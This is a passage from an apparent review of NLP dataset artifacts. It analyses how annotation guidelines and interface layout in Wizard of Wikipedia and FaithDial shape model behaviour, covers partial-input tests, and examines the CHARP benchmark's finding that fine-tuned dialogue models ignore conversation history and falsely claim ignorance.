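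In Wizard of Wikipedia, the important part of the layout is the list of sentences from which the wizard picked a knowledge snippet. Lotfi, De Bruyn and colleagues (2023), in *Follow the Knowledge*, suspected that wizards often just picked sentences in the order they appeared on the page. They wrote three rules for predicting the wizard's choice without using the text of the conversation or the sentences. The third rule selects the sentence that follows the wizard's previous choice in the same passage. If there isn't one, it selects the next unused sentence of the article on the conversation's topic. The researchers compared the rules with a classifier that did use the text, based on RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT.

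| Method | Correct, topics also in the training data | Correct, new topics |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Always the first sentence of the topic article | 18.1% | 18.9% |
| One sentence further down the topic article each turn | 24.0% | 24.6% |
| The next sentence in the last passage used | 28.3% | 30.2% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 28.6% | 26.6% |

The third rule almost matched the classifier on familiar topics and beat it on new ones. When Lotfi and colleagues added markers to the classifier's input to show which sentence came next, its accuracy rose to 32.8% and 33.8%. Earlier researchers had built elaborate models of how knowledge flows through a conversation, but some of that flow may reflect the order of sentences in a Wikipedia article.

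The rule is wrong about 70% of the time, so wizards did not follow it mechanically. Following it can also be sensible, because the next sentence of an article often continues the same subject. But people who tried to guess the wizard's choice from the conversation alone were right only 17.1% of the time on familiar topics. Several sentences usually fit the conversation, and position on the page seems to have helped wizards choose between them.

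Lotfi and colleagues partly blame the interface, which had a long list of sentences. The search results also changed between turns, and only the topic article was certain to remain, which made it a safe and convenient choice.

Lotfi and colleagues found a looser version of the same habit in Topical-Chat. Its workers received numbered sections of facts about three subjects, along with a news article that mentioned all three. The average conversation drew on the start of the article and then on the first, second and third sections in turn, even though the numbering was arbitrary. The trend was noisy, and a straight line fitted to the position of the source text over the course of a conversation explained only about a fifth of the variation.

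### From page order to fallback replies

FaithDial's workers rewrote the wizards' replies but kept the snippets the wizards had chosen. If many of those snippets follow the order of a page more closely than the seeker's questions, they will more often fail to answer the questions, and workers following the ignorance rule will write more fallback replies. This is an inference, because Lotfi and colleagues did not examine FaithDial and said they had yet to study the effect on replies.

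Their figures make the inference plausible. The seeker began every conversation in FaithDial, and in conversations of that type the wizard's first snippet came from the topic article 88% of the time. It was the first sentence of its passage in 58% of cases, compared with about 10% for a random choice. An encyclopedia article usually opens with a definition, which is of little use to someone who already knows the subject, as in the surfing conversation.

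In *Multi-Sentence Knowledge Selection in Open-Domain Dialogue*, Eric, Chartier and colleagues (2022) found more direct evidence that the snippets often suited the conversation poorly. They showed ten annotators a Wizard of Wikipedia conversation up to a given point, with about 30 candidate snippets, and asked which ones could help with a relevant reply. A snippet counted as relevant if at least six of the ten chose it. The wizard's original choice was among the candidates in 697 conversations. In 160 of these (23%), it did not count as relevant, and in 136 of those 160, at least one other candidate did.

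In one of these conversations, the seeker says they have had their heart broken a few times and asks, "how about you?" The wizard's snippet was about two characters in a television comedy on the day before Valentine's Day. The annotators preferred other sentences, including one about the emotional pain of a broken heart. A FaithDial worker with only the television snippet could hardly have written anything except a disclaimer followed by an irrelevant fact.

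Eric and colleagues asked whether snippets were relevant, which is a lower standard than whether they answer a question, so the 23% does not estimate how many snippets leave a question unanswered. More than half of the seekers' messages in their sample were general statements that needed no answer. They attribute the poor snippets to noise in the original data and did not check whether page order was responsible. Better snippets would not make all fallback replies unnecessary, since some questions, such as whether the wizard has had its heart broken, cannot be answered from Wikipedia. The inference applies mainly to objective questions, which preceded half of FaithDial's fallback replies.

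Someone with both datasets could test this by marking each snippet that directly follows the previous one on its page, then comparing the rate of fallback replies for these snippets with the rate for the rest. If the rates were the same, page order would not be the cause.

### Copied wording and written rules

These studies cover examples that workers copied, words that workers picked up from guidelines, and the order in which a screen or document presented information. None of them tested a written instruction to acknowledge ignorance.

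Counting patterns is also less informative for FaithDial than for MC-TACO, because FaithDial's instructions asked for the pattern. If 88% of questions begin with "how long", workers have probably missed other ways of asking. But if a sixth or a third of replies begin with "I'm not sure, but", the count alone is not enough to tell whether the workers were careless or the snippets lacked the answers.

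The experiments are more useful for suggesting how workers might have carried out the rule. Workers shown a few sample fallback replies would probably have reused the phrasing, as the writers of happy moments did. That would make the wording of admissions of ignorance more uniform and so easier for a model to learn. Reusing the phrasing would not by itself make workers claim ignorance when the snippet contained the answer.

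### Recommendations for writing and monitoring instructions

Parmar and colleagues recommend making the examples in instructions more diverse. Dataset creators could include many examples, rephrase them with a language model, or keep a growing pool of workers' answers and show each new worker a different random sample. Adding examples isn't enough on its own. ClariQ had 18, more than almost any other dataset in the survey, and the dominant pattern was still more common in what its workers wrote than in the examples.

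In *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)*, Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues (2025) collected 4,789 stereotypes about nationalities in a shared, growing pool. Each participant rated an existing entry and could add new ones. The system then showed the new entries to other participants, favoring those close to each participant's own culture. They report more unique entries than earlier projects that used fixed examples. Workers who build on each other's entries can also pass on mistakes. When Jiang and colleagues gave workers other workers' paraphrases to reword, variety rose from 68 to 74 on the PINC scale, but the share with the right meaning fell from 74% to 68%.

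Parmar and colleagues also advise researchers to check for recurring word patterns during data collection and compare them with the instructions. During evaluation, researchers should test whether a model's score depends on those patterns. For a dataset like FaithDial, the first check would reveal stock phrases such as "I couldn't say, but". More varied examples would reduce this repetition, but every fallback reply would still consist of an admission and a fact, because the rule requires both. The second check would need answerable questions, which the FaithDial team's test lacked.

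Lotfi and colleagues suggest considering, from the annotator's side, whether the size of the list or the layout encourages people to take shortcuts. As a further precaution, Taskmaster-1 used two sets of guidelines, which later allowed Hansen and Søgaard to measure the effect of instruction order. If the FaithDial team had likewise left the ignorance rule out of some workers' guidelines, the comparison would have shown how many fallback replies the rule added.

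## Tests that remove part of the input

Researchers can measure how much FaithDial's replies depend on the conversation by hiding part of the input from a model and seeing how much worse it performs. Gururangan and colleagues did this with SNLI by training a classifier on the hypotheses without the premises.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the standard procedure. A researcher removes part of the input from every training and test example, trains a new model from scratch on what remains, and tests it. If the new model scores well, the missing part was less necessary than the task implies.

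Another variant avoids training a new model by taking one trained on the full input and removing part of the input only during testing. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, explain why neither variant can establish whether a model relies on a shortcut. Training a new model on partial input shows how much information that input contains, but doesn't test the original model. Testing the original model on partial input does, but its behavior may only reflect that it has never seen such input before.

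### What the history is worth in training

For knowledge-grounded dialogue, the important quantity is how much a model gains from reading the conversation history H when it already has the snippet K. It follows from the training loss in the background section. Let Y be the human reply and p the true probabilities in the dataset. A model that reads only K and gives the reply a probability q(Y | K) has an average loss of

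E[−log q(Y | K)] = E[−log p(Y | K)] + E[log (p(Y | K) / q(Y | K))].

The last term measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero when q equals p, so the lowest achievable loss is E[−log p(Y | K)]. By the same argument, a model that reads both inputs can do no better than E[−log p(Y | H, K)]. The difference between the two is

E[−log p(Y | K)] − E[−log p(Y | H, K)] = E[log (p(Y | H, K) / p(Y | K))] = I(Y; H | K).

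This is the conditional mutual information between the reply and the history, given the snippet. It is zero if, for any snippet, the history makes no difference to what the human wrote.

Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, show that this answer is not specific to one loss function. They measure the benefit of extra information by how much it lowers the best achievable loss. They require that this benefit not increase when the outcome is simplified without losing anything it reveals about the extra information. If there are at least three possible outcomes, the benefit must then equal the conditional mutual information, up to a constant factor.

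Reading the dialogue history may reduce a model's loss only slightly, even when some replies depend on it. Suppose one snippet in ten contains two facts, each used half the time, and the history determines which one the worker used. The replies to the other nine are completely predictable from the snippet. When there are two facts, a model without the history can only give each a probability of 50%, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, while a model with the history has no loss. Averaged over all replies, reading the history reduces the loss by about 0.069. Training also averages the loss over the words in a reply, so if replies have 20 words, the reduction is about 0.0035 per word.

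In this example, a model that ignores the history and guesses would choose the wrong fact in only 5% of all replies, but in half of the replies where the history matters.

Paranjape and Manning (2021), in *Human-like informative conversations*, calculated the same quantity for individual replies. They fine-tuned a model on Topical-Chat and measured how much the conversation history raised a reply's log probability when the model already had the snippet. A reply that copied almost all of its snippet scored 4, while one that first acknowledged the other speaker scored 14. A simpler measure that left out the snippet gave both replies 18, because the snippet and the conversation were about the same subject. Human judges found the higher-scoring replies better at acknowledging earlier turns 74% of the time.

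In FaithDial, the history H includes the seeker's latest message, U, and all the older turns, O. The gain divides accordingly:

I(Y; H | K) = I(Y; U | K) + I(Y; O | U, K).

The first term is the value of the latest message, and the second is what the older turns add. The sister's job in France belongs to the second term. If the latest message is valuable but the older turns add almost nothing in a dataset, a model would learn to answer the current question without using what the seeker said earlier.

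### Cutting the history in FaithDial

Ghaddar and colleagues tried both variants of the test on FaithDial. They fine-tuned GODEL-base, a version of T5 further trained on 551 million multi-turn dialogues. In both fine-tuning and testing, they used either the full history or only the last three, two, one or zero turns. With one turn, the model presumably received only the seeker's latest message, and with none it received only the snippet. Conversations averaged seven turns, but they observed no effect on performance from including more than three.

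They compared each reply with the human-written one using BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, and BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meaning. They also used BERTScore to compare each reply with the snippet. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| History in training | History in testing | BLEU | BERTScore, human reply | BERTScore, snippet | Hallucinated, according to the Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
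| All | All | 15.5 | 70.2 | 80.5 | 0.3% |
| All | 3 turns | 15.3 | 69.9 | 79.9 | 0.4% |
| All | 2 turns | 15.1 | 69.9 | 80.6 | 0.3% |
| All | 1 turn | 14.3 | 69.4 | 81.1 | 0.3% |
| All | None | 13.1 | 66.6 | 82.1 | 0.0% |
| 1 turn | 1 turn | 14.3 | 69.5 | 81.3 | 0.2% |
| None | None | 12.7 | 67.1 | 83.9 | 0.0% |
| 1 turn | All | 15.0 | 69.8 | 78.2 | 0.6% |
| None | All | 11.9 | 65.8 | 72.8 | 8.4% |

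The model trained and tested without any of the conversation still reached a BLEU score of 12.7, compared with 15.5 for the model given the full input. Ghaddar and colleagues think it mostly learned to paraphrase the snippet. That would work well on FaithDial, because the workers had to paraphrase the snippet too. When the researchers gave this model the full history, its hallucination rate rose to 8.4%. They suggest that it treated the conversation as a long snippet and drew facts from it.

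From these results, they conclude that the history "is ignored not only during inference but also during model training", and they write in their abstract that the dataset may bias models towards "completely ignoring" it. The table supports a weaker claim, because a model that completely ignored the history would score the same with or without it. For the model trained on the full history, removing all the older turns lowers BLEU by 1.2 points, and removing the last turn as well lowers it by another 1.2. BERTScore against the human reply falls by 0.8 and then by 2.8. The seeker's latest message therefore matters as much as all the earlier turns by BLEU, and much more by BERTScore.

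Most of the conversation history's effect comes from the turn just before the seeker's message, though older turns have some effect too. Cutting the full history to the last two turns lowers BLEU by 0.4 points, and cutting from two turns to one lowers it by another 0.8. The second-to-last turn is normally the wizard's previous reply, which may help the model interpret a follow-up question or avoid repeating itself. The researchers report one score per setting, with no margin of error, so differences of a few tenths may be noise.

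Elazar and colleagues' concern about unfamiliar input does not seem to change the conclusion here. When tested on only the last turn, the model trained on the full history and the one trained on a single turn both scored 14.3. This makes sense because the seeker starts every FaithDial conversation, so the full-history model had also trained on single-message inputs. It had never trained on inputs without a message, but on those it still scored close to the model trained that way, 0.4 points higher on BLEU and 0.5 points lower on BERTScore.

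### Replies closer to the snippet

As the researchers removed more of the conversation, the replies generally became more similar to the snippet, from 80.5 with the full history to 82.1 with none. The Critic found no hallucinations in the replies written without any history, so the model scored best on both measures when its input did not include the seeker's question.

The same effect appears in a model trained on the original Wizard of Wikipedia instead of FaithDial. In *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue*, Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned T5 on that dataset and randomly deleted words from its input during testing. Deleting words from the history raised the replies' scores on a classifier that measures support from the snippet, but made the replies fit the conversation less well. Deleting words from the snippet had the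 opposite effect. A model with two sources of information will rely more on one when it loses the other. Wizard of Wikipedia had no rule about admitting ignorance, so the rule cannot be the general reason replies move closer to the snippet when the conversation is removed.

The effect in FaithDial is also modest. Removing the whole conversation produced a rise of 1.6 points, which means the replies were already very close to the snippet when the model had the full input.

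### Turns that are unnecessary and turns that go unused

The small effect of the older turns may mean that the test conversations rarely require them, or that the model cannot use them when they are required. Cutting the history on FaithDial's own test set cannot distinguish between these explanations, because even a model that uses the history perfectly would lose little on questions that are clear without it.

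One result suggests that the model could make some use of older turns. The model trained only on the latest message scored 14.3 BLEU when tested with one turn and 15.0 with the full history. Ghaddar and colleagues take this as a sign that the older turns are largely irrelevant and do not distract the model. But the extra turns improved the score even though its FaithDial training did not include them, and the model may have learned to use them from the millions of dialogues in its earlier training. A gain of 0.7 points does not show that it could remember a fact and reason from it, as the question about the baker requires.

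Real conversations with chatbots often don't need their older turns either. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, write replies to 350 conversations from public chat logs, with more or less of the history included. GPT-5 judged the replies written with a shortened history against those written with the full history. Three of the four models wrote replies of comparable quality when given only the last exchange and the user's current message. All four did clearly worse with the current message alone. These settings correspond to three turns and one turn in FaithDial, where GODEL-base lost 0.2 and 1.2 BLEU points, respectively.

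Huang and colleagues estimate that 36.4% of user messages in the chats they studied were self-contained. So FaithDial is not unusual in rarely needing turns from far back, and its annotators may not have created this property. However, the chats had no knowledge snippet, and the models had not been fine-tuned on FaithDial. In about 14% of turns, GPT-5.2 relied too much on earlier replies, for example by repeating a false fact or reusing code that no longer applied. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, these errors disappeared in every case they tested. A model can therefore depend heavily on history in some turns even if removing most of it makes little difference on average.

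Research on SNLI shows that a model that could ignore the premise does not necessarily do so. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained separate RoBERTa models on the hypotheses alone and on complete examples, which reached 70% and 91% accuracy respectively. They then selected examples that a simpler model could label correctly and edited the premises by hand so that the correct label changed. One edit changed the premise from a girl walking an ox through a green field to a girl riding an ox through the Sahara, which made the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" true instead of false. A model that used only the hypothesis would have kept the old label.

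The model trained on complete examples gave the correct new label for 76% to 90% of the edited SNLI examples in five of the six kinds of change. In the sixth, where the hypothesis changed from possibly true to definitely true, it was correct only 42% of the time. These results suggest that the model usually used the premise despite the artifacts in its training data, though the paper's title slightly overstates this.

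Elazar and colleagues automated this kind of test. They replaced part of an input with the same part of a randomly chosen example and counted how often the model changed its answer. Across ten datasets, they found that reliance on partial input depended mainly on the data. They also found that GPT-3's answers depended less on the replaced part as they added examples to its prompt, even while its accuracy on the ordinary test improved.

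A similar test for FaithDial would keep the snippet and the seeker's latest message but replace the older turns with those of another conversation. This would show whether the older turns influence the model's replies, but it would be most informative for questions whose answers depend on those turns. FaithDial seems to have few such questions, which is why Ghaddar and colleagues wrote the CHARP conversations.

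### Predicting answerability from the question alone

Researchers can also use partial-input tests to study admissions of ignorance. If a classifier can tell from a question alone that the accompanying text does not answer it, a model can learn when to say "I don't know" without reading the text.

Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, tested this on three question-answering datasets. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, and TyDi QA contains questions from native speakers of 11 languages who wanted to know the answer. In both, a separate annotator then looked for the answer on a Wikipedia page. For SQuAD 2.0, crowd workers read a paragraph and deliberately wrote questions that it could not answer. Asai and Choi trained a BERT classifier on the questions alone and compared it with question-answering models that also had the text.

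| Accuracy in predicting whether the text answers the question | Natural Questions | TyDi QA | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 58.9% | 58.2% | 50.0% |
| Question only | 72.7% | 70.2% | 63.0% |
| Question and text | 82.5% | 79.4% | 94.1% |

On Natural Questions and TyDi QA, the question alone provided more than half of the improvement over always giving the most common label. Asai and Choi call the question-only score of 63% on SQuAD 2.0 surprisingly low and suggest that its workers wrote unanswerable questions that looked much like answerable ones. But that score is still 13 points higher than always giving the most common label would achieve, about the same gain as on the other two datasets. Adding the text helps more on SQuAD 2.0 than on the other two.

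Asai and Choi examined 50 Natural Questions examples that both the question-only classifier and the full model had labeled correctly, to find out what in the questions revealed the label. About a third were too vague or weren't proper questions, such as "history of 1st world war in Bangla language". Others contained telltale phrases, such as "which of the following" without a list of options. Some asked for rankings or lists, such as the top ten air defense systems in the world. Annotators often marked these as unanswerable because they could not find a single paragraph with the whole answer. This pattern comes partly from the annotation rules, which did not allow workers to combine paragraphs.

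The question-only classifier did much worse when it needed to know what was on the page. It misjudged 8.5% of the ill-formed questions but 33.9% of the ordinary factual questions paired with the wrong page. Although the full model for Natural Questions had the page text, its component for predicting the type of answer was only about as accurate as the question-only classifier. Asai and Choi suggest that most of the full model's advantage came from a later step that adjusted how confident the model had to be before answering.

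FaithDial probably contains similar clues, especially in personal questions such as whether the wizard surfs. Someone could test this by training a classifier to predict FaithDial's fallback replies from the question alone and reporting its accuracy separately for personal and factual questions. High accuracy on the factual questions would mean that models could learn from the question's wording when to claim ignorance, without checking the snippet.

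### How the tests can mislead

A model that succeeds with partial input may be working out the missing part. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four language models the answer options from multiple-choice questions without the questions. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the models did significantly better than they would have by always choosing the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points. The models did about as well when asked to guess the missing question and then answer it. The researchers examined 43 cases in which Llama 2 chose the correct answer this way and had guessed a question that one of the options answered. In 42% of them, the guessed question meant the same as the original.

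The same could happen with FaithDial. A snippet about standing waves in lakes and rivers makes it fairly easy to guess that the seeker asked about waves outside the ocean. GODEL-base scored 12.7 BLEU without any conversation, and some of those points may come from snippets that reveal the question, as well as from simply paraphrasing the snippet.

A poor score with partial input doesn't show that a dataset is free of artifacts either. Feng and colleagues demonstrate this with an artificial dataset in which the premise and the hypothesis each contain one code word. When the premise contains A, the label is "definitely true" if the hypothesis contains B, "definitely false" if it contains F, and "possibly true" if it contains D. Other pairs follow the same scheme, so each word appears equally often with all three labels. A model that sees only one sentence can therefore do no better than guess,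 but a model that sees both can get every example right by memorizing nine pairs of words, without understanding language.

They found a milder case of this in SNLI. A BERT classifier was right 70.1% of the time with the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also saw the last noun of the premise. With that noun, it solved 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only model had got wrong. In one, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the noun was "camera". A person could not tell from this whether the hypothesis was true, but in the training data, children who look at a camera are usually smiling.

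A shortcut for admitting ignorance could also depend on both parts of the input. A model might output "I don't know" whenever the question and the snippet share few words. This rule would often work, but it would fail when a snippet answered the question in different words, and neither a question-only test nor a snippet-only test would reveal it. Models can also make the opposite mistake. When Asai and Choi's full model was given the question "who sang the song angel of my life" and a page about a different song, "My Life", it confidently answered Billy Joel.

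## CHARP: paired test questions with and without a need for the history

CHARP (Conversation History AwaReness Probing) has 2,160 test items. Ghaddar and colleagues prepared them from 1,080 conversations, each with two versions of the seeker's last message. The easy version (eCHARP) makes sense by itself, while the hard version (hCHARP) makes sense only with an earlier part of the conversation. The earlier turns, the snippet and the correct reply are the same in both, and the snippet always contains the information the seeker needs.

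*CHARPEVAL* (Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues, 2025), a later extension of the test, prints one of the pairs. The seeker first says they like to bake bread in their spare time, and later mentions cooking cake, stews and broths. In the easy version, the seeker ends by asking what ingredients they need to start baking bread. In the hard version, they ask what they need to get started "baking in my spare time". The snippet lists sugar and flour for cake, and flour, water, yeast and salt for bread. The correct reply to both questions is the list for bread.

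An awkward snippet or an obscure topic should hurt a model equally on both versions, so if the model does worse on the hard version, the changed question must be the cause. Either the model failed to use the earlier turns it needed, or the new wording misled it.

### Building the pairs

The annotators started from FaithDial's validation set, which researchers use to monitor training, not for training itself. For each item, they received the conversation so far, the seeker's last message, the snippet and the wizard's reply. They were to change the earlier turns only where necessary and as little as possible, but could rewrite the rest freely. The conversation about the baker shows how much they changed.

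| | Original in FaithDial | Hard version in CHARP |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the conversation | The seeker's sister is a baker who makes mostly cakes, pies and other pastries | The same, but she works for Ladurée in France |
| Seeker's last message | The sister makes some of the best pastries in the area | Could she work in a different country with great opportunities for bakers? |
| Snippet | Baking is very old, because grains have been a staple food for millennia | France has 34,000 bakeries; bread is a significant part of German cuisine, and Germany has about 10,000 |
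| Correct reply | That's great, and baking is as old as the use of grains as a staple | She could try Germany, because of its bread and its 10,000 or so bakeries |

In the original, the seeker does not ask for anything at the end, and the wizard only has to restate the snippet's single idea. In the edited version, the wizard has to pick one half of the snippet and turn it into advice. The easy version has the same snippet and correct reply, but the seeker rules out France in the last message.

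The annotation rules limited each snippet to two sentences and 30 words, with one relevant fact and one distracting fact. The last message had to ask for a specific piece of information, and the snippet had to allow only one valid reply. Ghaddar and colleagues wanted to avoid questions with several good answers because automatic metrics cannot score such questions well. They also limited the hard questions to simple reasoning and working out what an expression refers to. Unlike FaithDial's workers, the annotators did not have to paraphrase more than a well-formed reply required.

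The researchers interviewed 20 candidates, hired four and paid them $19 an hour. Experts revised the work daily, and the annotators completed only about eight examples an hour.

Even so, some published items do not follow the rules closely. In the bread conversation, the seeker has just mentioned cake, so a helpful person who was asked about "baking in my spare time" might well list the ingredients for both. In another item, the seeker says they like the color salmon and might paint their new car that color. The snippet has one sentence about Michelangelo painting the Sistine Chapel and one about the versatility and elegance of salmon. The seeker's last message doesn't ask for information, so a person could reply sensibly without either fact.

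### Sorting the replies

Annotators then judged replies from two small models that the researchers had fine-tuned on FaithDial: FLAN-base, the version of Flan-T5 that recited the bakery figures, and GODEL-base, the model from the experiments with shortened histories. The annotators put each reply into one of seven categories, C1 for correct replies and W1 to W6 for wrong ones.

| Kind of reply | FLAN-base, easy | FLAN-base, hard | GODEL-base, easy | GODEL-base, hard |
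|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: properly addresses the seeker's message | 23% | 10% | 21% | 13% |
| W1: addresses it but adds information from outside the snippet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| W2: repeats the whole snippet, including the irrelevant part | 49% | 49% | 34% | 36% |
| W3: claims not to know, then repeats some or all of the snippet, although the answer is in it | 3% | 14% | 7% | 12% |
| W4: repeats only the irrelevant part | 20% | 20% | 32% | 31% |
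| W5: combines the facts into something wrong or contradictory | 4% | 7% | 6% | 7% |
| W6: wrong for another reason, such as severe hallucination | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The cupcake conversation, with its snippet about pizza and cupcake toppings, shows the three most important errors. FLAN-base repeated both sentences of the snippet (W2). GODEL-base gave only the sentence about pepperoni on pizza (W4). The fine-tuned Llama 2 responded that it didn't know, then gave the same fact about pizza (W3).

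To check the judgments, three annotators each categorized the replies to 64 randomly chosen items from each half of the test. For the models trained on FaithDial, their agreement had a kappa coefficient between 0.93 and 0.96, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These values are very high, so the categories are evidently easy to tell apart. But the annotators came from the team that wrote the test, and they knew which reply was expected. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that an outsider would consider every reply in W2 a failure, particularly in the bread conversation.

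Both models did badly. FLAN-base answered fewer than a quarter of the easy questions correctly and a tenth of the hard ones. About two thirds of all replies recited either the whole snippet or only the irrelevant part, and this share was almost the same for both halves. The severe hallucinations that FaithDial was meant to prevent hardly ever occurred.

The clearest change between the halves was in false claims of ignorance. They rose by 11 percentage points for FLAN-base and 5 for GODEL-base. With n = 1,080 replies per half, and treating the halves as separate samples, the standard error of the difference for GODEL-base is

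√(0.07 × 0.93 / 1,080 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 1,080) ≈ 0.013,

or 1.3 percentage points. Its rise is about four times that size, so chance is an unlikely explanation even for the weaker of the two results.

### Why false claims of ignorance point to the guideline

Ghaddar and colleagues trace this increase to FaithDial's annotation guide. Suppose a model takes in the last message and the snippet but makes little use of the earlier turns. When the seeker asks about baking bread, the model can match the question to a snippet about bread. When the question depends on something the seeker said five turns ago, the same snippet may look irrelevant. The model then writes a fallback reply, as FaithDial's workers had to when a snippet was irrelevant. That reply would be correct under their rule if there were no earlier turns.

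The false claims of ignorance fit the ignorance rule more closely than any other result for the two models. Losing track of a conversation could cause a small model to make many kinds of mistakes, but it wouldn't particularly explain why the model says it doesn't know and then presents the snippet. The error also became more common when the question seemed harder to answer from the snippet, which was the situation the rule covered. The two kinds of recitation did not change in this way. FLAN-base's correct replies fell by 13 points, and its false claims of ignorance rose by 11.

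We can't tell from the totals whether the model answered those questions correctly in the easy version and claimed ignorance in the hard one. FLAN-base might instead have gone from correct replies to recitation on some items, and from recitation to claims of ignorance on others. Because CHARP's questions come in pairs, researchers could compare the model's replies to the two versions of each item, but Ghaddar and colleagues report only the percentages for each half.

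The Llama 2 reply about cupcakes also fits their explanation less well than it first seems to. The seeker asked for the most popular topping, and the snippet gives the most popular topping for pizza in almost the same words. A model that ignored the history would probably have answered with the pizza topping, as GODEL-base did. Llama 2 seems to have used the history enough to detect that the conversation was not about pizza, but then missed the sentence about cupcakes. Its reply has the form of a FaithDial fallback reply, but it probably came from misreading the snippet.

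The models might instead claim ignorance when a question and a snippet share few words. The easy question about ingredients shares the word "bread" with the snippet, while the hard question does not, so this shortcut could also produce more errors on the hard half. Researchers could separate the two explanations with self-contained questions that avoid the snippet's wording, such as "What goes into a homemade loaf?" If false claims of ignorance rose on those questions too, the cause would be the wording.

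Under either explanation, the model would be using a reply it had learned from FaithDial in the wrong place. The explanations differ on what triggers that reply, and therefore on which training data would help. More questions that depend on earlier turns would help if the model fails to use the history, while answerable questions in varied wording would help if it relies on shared words.

This category includes replies that repeat "part or all" of the snippet after the claim of ignorance, so some may contain the answer, like the edited FaithDial reply about the old style of cardigan. Such a reply is oddly worded but still useful to the seeker, unlike one that adds a fact about pizza. Ghaddar and colleagues do not report how many replies of each kind there were.

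The ignorance rule also depends on judging whether a snippet contains the answer, but CHARP tests only cases where it does. A model that never admitted ignorance would therefore make no errors in this judgment on CHARP, even if it invented answers when other snippets lacked them. The FaithDial team's 200 unanswerable questions had the opposite limitation, since a model that always admitted ignorance would make no such errors on them. A third version of each CHARP item, with the relevant fact deleted from the snippet, would show whether a model can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

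False claims of ignorance are also a minority of the failures. On the hard half, 90% of FLAN-base's replies are wrong, and 14% of its replies falsely claim ignorance. For GODEL-base, the figures are 87% and 12%. Most of the other wrong replies are recitation.

### Low scores on the easy half

The abstract of the CHARP paper attributes the models' poor performance primarily to their inability to attend to and reason over the conversation history. If "history" means the turns before the last message, the results do not support this. FLAN-base failed on 77% of the easy questions, which do not require those turns, and on 90% of the hard ones, which do. Needing the earlier turns added 13 points to an already high failure rate. For GODEL-base, it added 8 points to 79%.

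Ghaddar and colleagues also use "history" in a wider sense that includes the last message. They argue that a model that copies the whole snippet, whatever the seeker has just asked, is in effect ignoring the entire conversation. This fits the finding that models recited the snippet equally often on both halves. But the models did not ignore the last message altogether, since FLAN-base dropped the French figure when the seeker ruled out France.

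According to the researchers, low scores on the easy half would indicate a shift in domain or task. The domain has changed little, since CHARP's conversations come from FaithDial and mostly keep its topics, but the task has changed more. Dziri and colleagues describe the wizard's source as typically a single sentence. In their training data, snippets averaged 27 tokens (words or word fragments) and the wizard's replies 20, so a reply usually had room for most of its snippet. CHARP's snippets are about as long, but the reply is meant to leave out half of each one. Correct replies in CHARP are much less similar to their snippets than those in FaithDial's validation set, with a BERTScore of 69.9 against 84.3.

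FaithDial also defined the wizard's task more loosely. Its formal definition allows the wizard either to reply to a direct question or to provide information about the general topic of the conversation. A wizard who answered the baker's sibling with facts about French and German bakeries would arguably have met that definition, but the same reply is wrong in CHARP. A model trained on FaithDial may therefore recite two facts because its training rarely required it to choose between them, rather than because anyone told the workers to acknowledge ignorance.

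This is a strong objection to blaming the ignorance rule for recitation, but the guidelines as a whole may still be partly to blame. They pushed workers to use snippet content in most edits, and a model could restate a whole snippet with little harm when it held a single idea, whereas in CHARP the same habit was a mistake. The unfamiliar task and the guidelines could therefore both have contributed, with the ignorance rule as only one of several instructions that encouraged the habit. The objection is also weaker for the increase in false claims of ignorance, because both versions of an item have the same two-fact snippet.

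The order of the facts may matter as well. In all four conversations that Ghaddar and colleagues print across the two papers, the distracting fact comes before the relevant one: pizza before cupcakes, France before Germany, Michelangelo before salmon, and cake before bread. Four examples are too few to establish a pattern, but CHARP's annotators worked from instructions that the researchers call "template-like", and such instructions can leave artifacts of their own. If this order is common throughout the test, a model that simply paraphrases from the start of the snippet will begin with the wrong fact. Reversing the order in half of the items would show how much of the recitation is due to the order.

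### Models that prefer the irrelevant fact without FaithDial training

CHARPEVAL provides some evidence on whether models favor the irrelevant fact only after fine-tuning on FaithDial. Ghaddar and colleagues had annotators write five wrong replies for each CHARP item. One gives the irrelevant fact from the snippet. The others include a true statement from outside the snippet, common facts about the things it mentions, and a stock phrase, which for the bread conversation is "The best thing since sliced bread." The researchers then calculated which of the six replies was most likely to follow the conversation according to each of 13 open-weight models, released between 2023 and 2024, without fine-tuning them on FaithDial.

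The best models ranked the correct reply first in about half of the items, compared with 17% for random choice. The irrelevant fact was the most common wrong choice for every model. Its share ranged from 27% to 66% of items across models, test halves and prompts with or without examples, but was nearly the same on both halves. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, ranked the irrelevant fact first in 33% of hard items and 32% of easy ones when given no examples. A model evidently doesn't need to be fine-tuned on FaithDial to rank this kind of reply highly, and whether the question requires earlier turns makes little difference.

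However, a model that ranks a reply highly won't necessarily write it. With three examples in its prompt, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 ranked the irrelevant fact first in 62% of CHARPEVAL's hard items. When it wrote its own replies to CHARP's hard questions, also with three examples, annotators found none that gave only the irrelevant fact. The prompts were not identical, but such a large difference suggests that the ranking also measures something else. The researchers acknowledge that their score reflects how fluent the whole text is, and a sentence that closely follows the snippet's wording may have an advantage.

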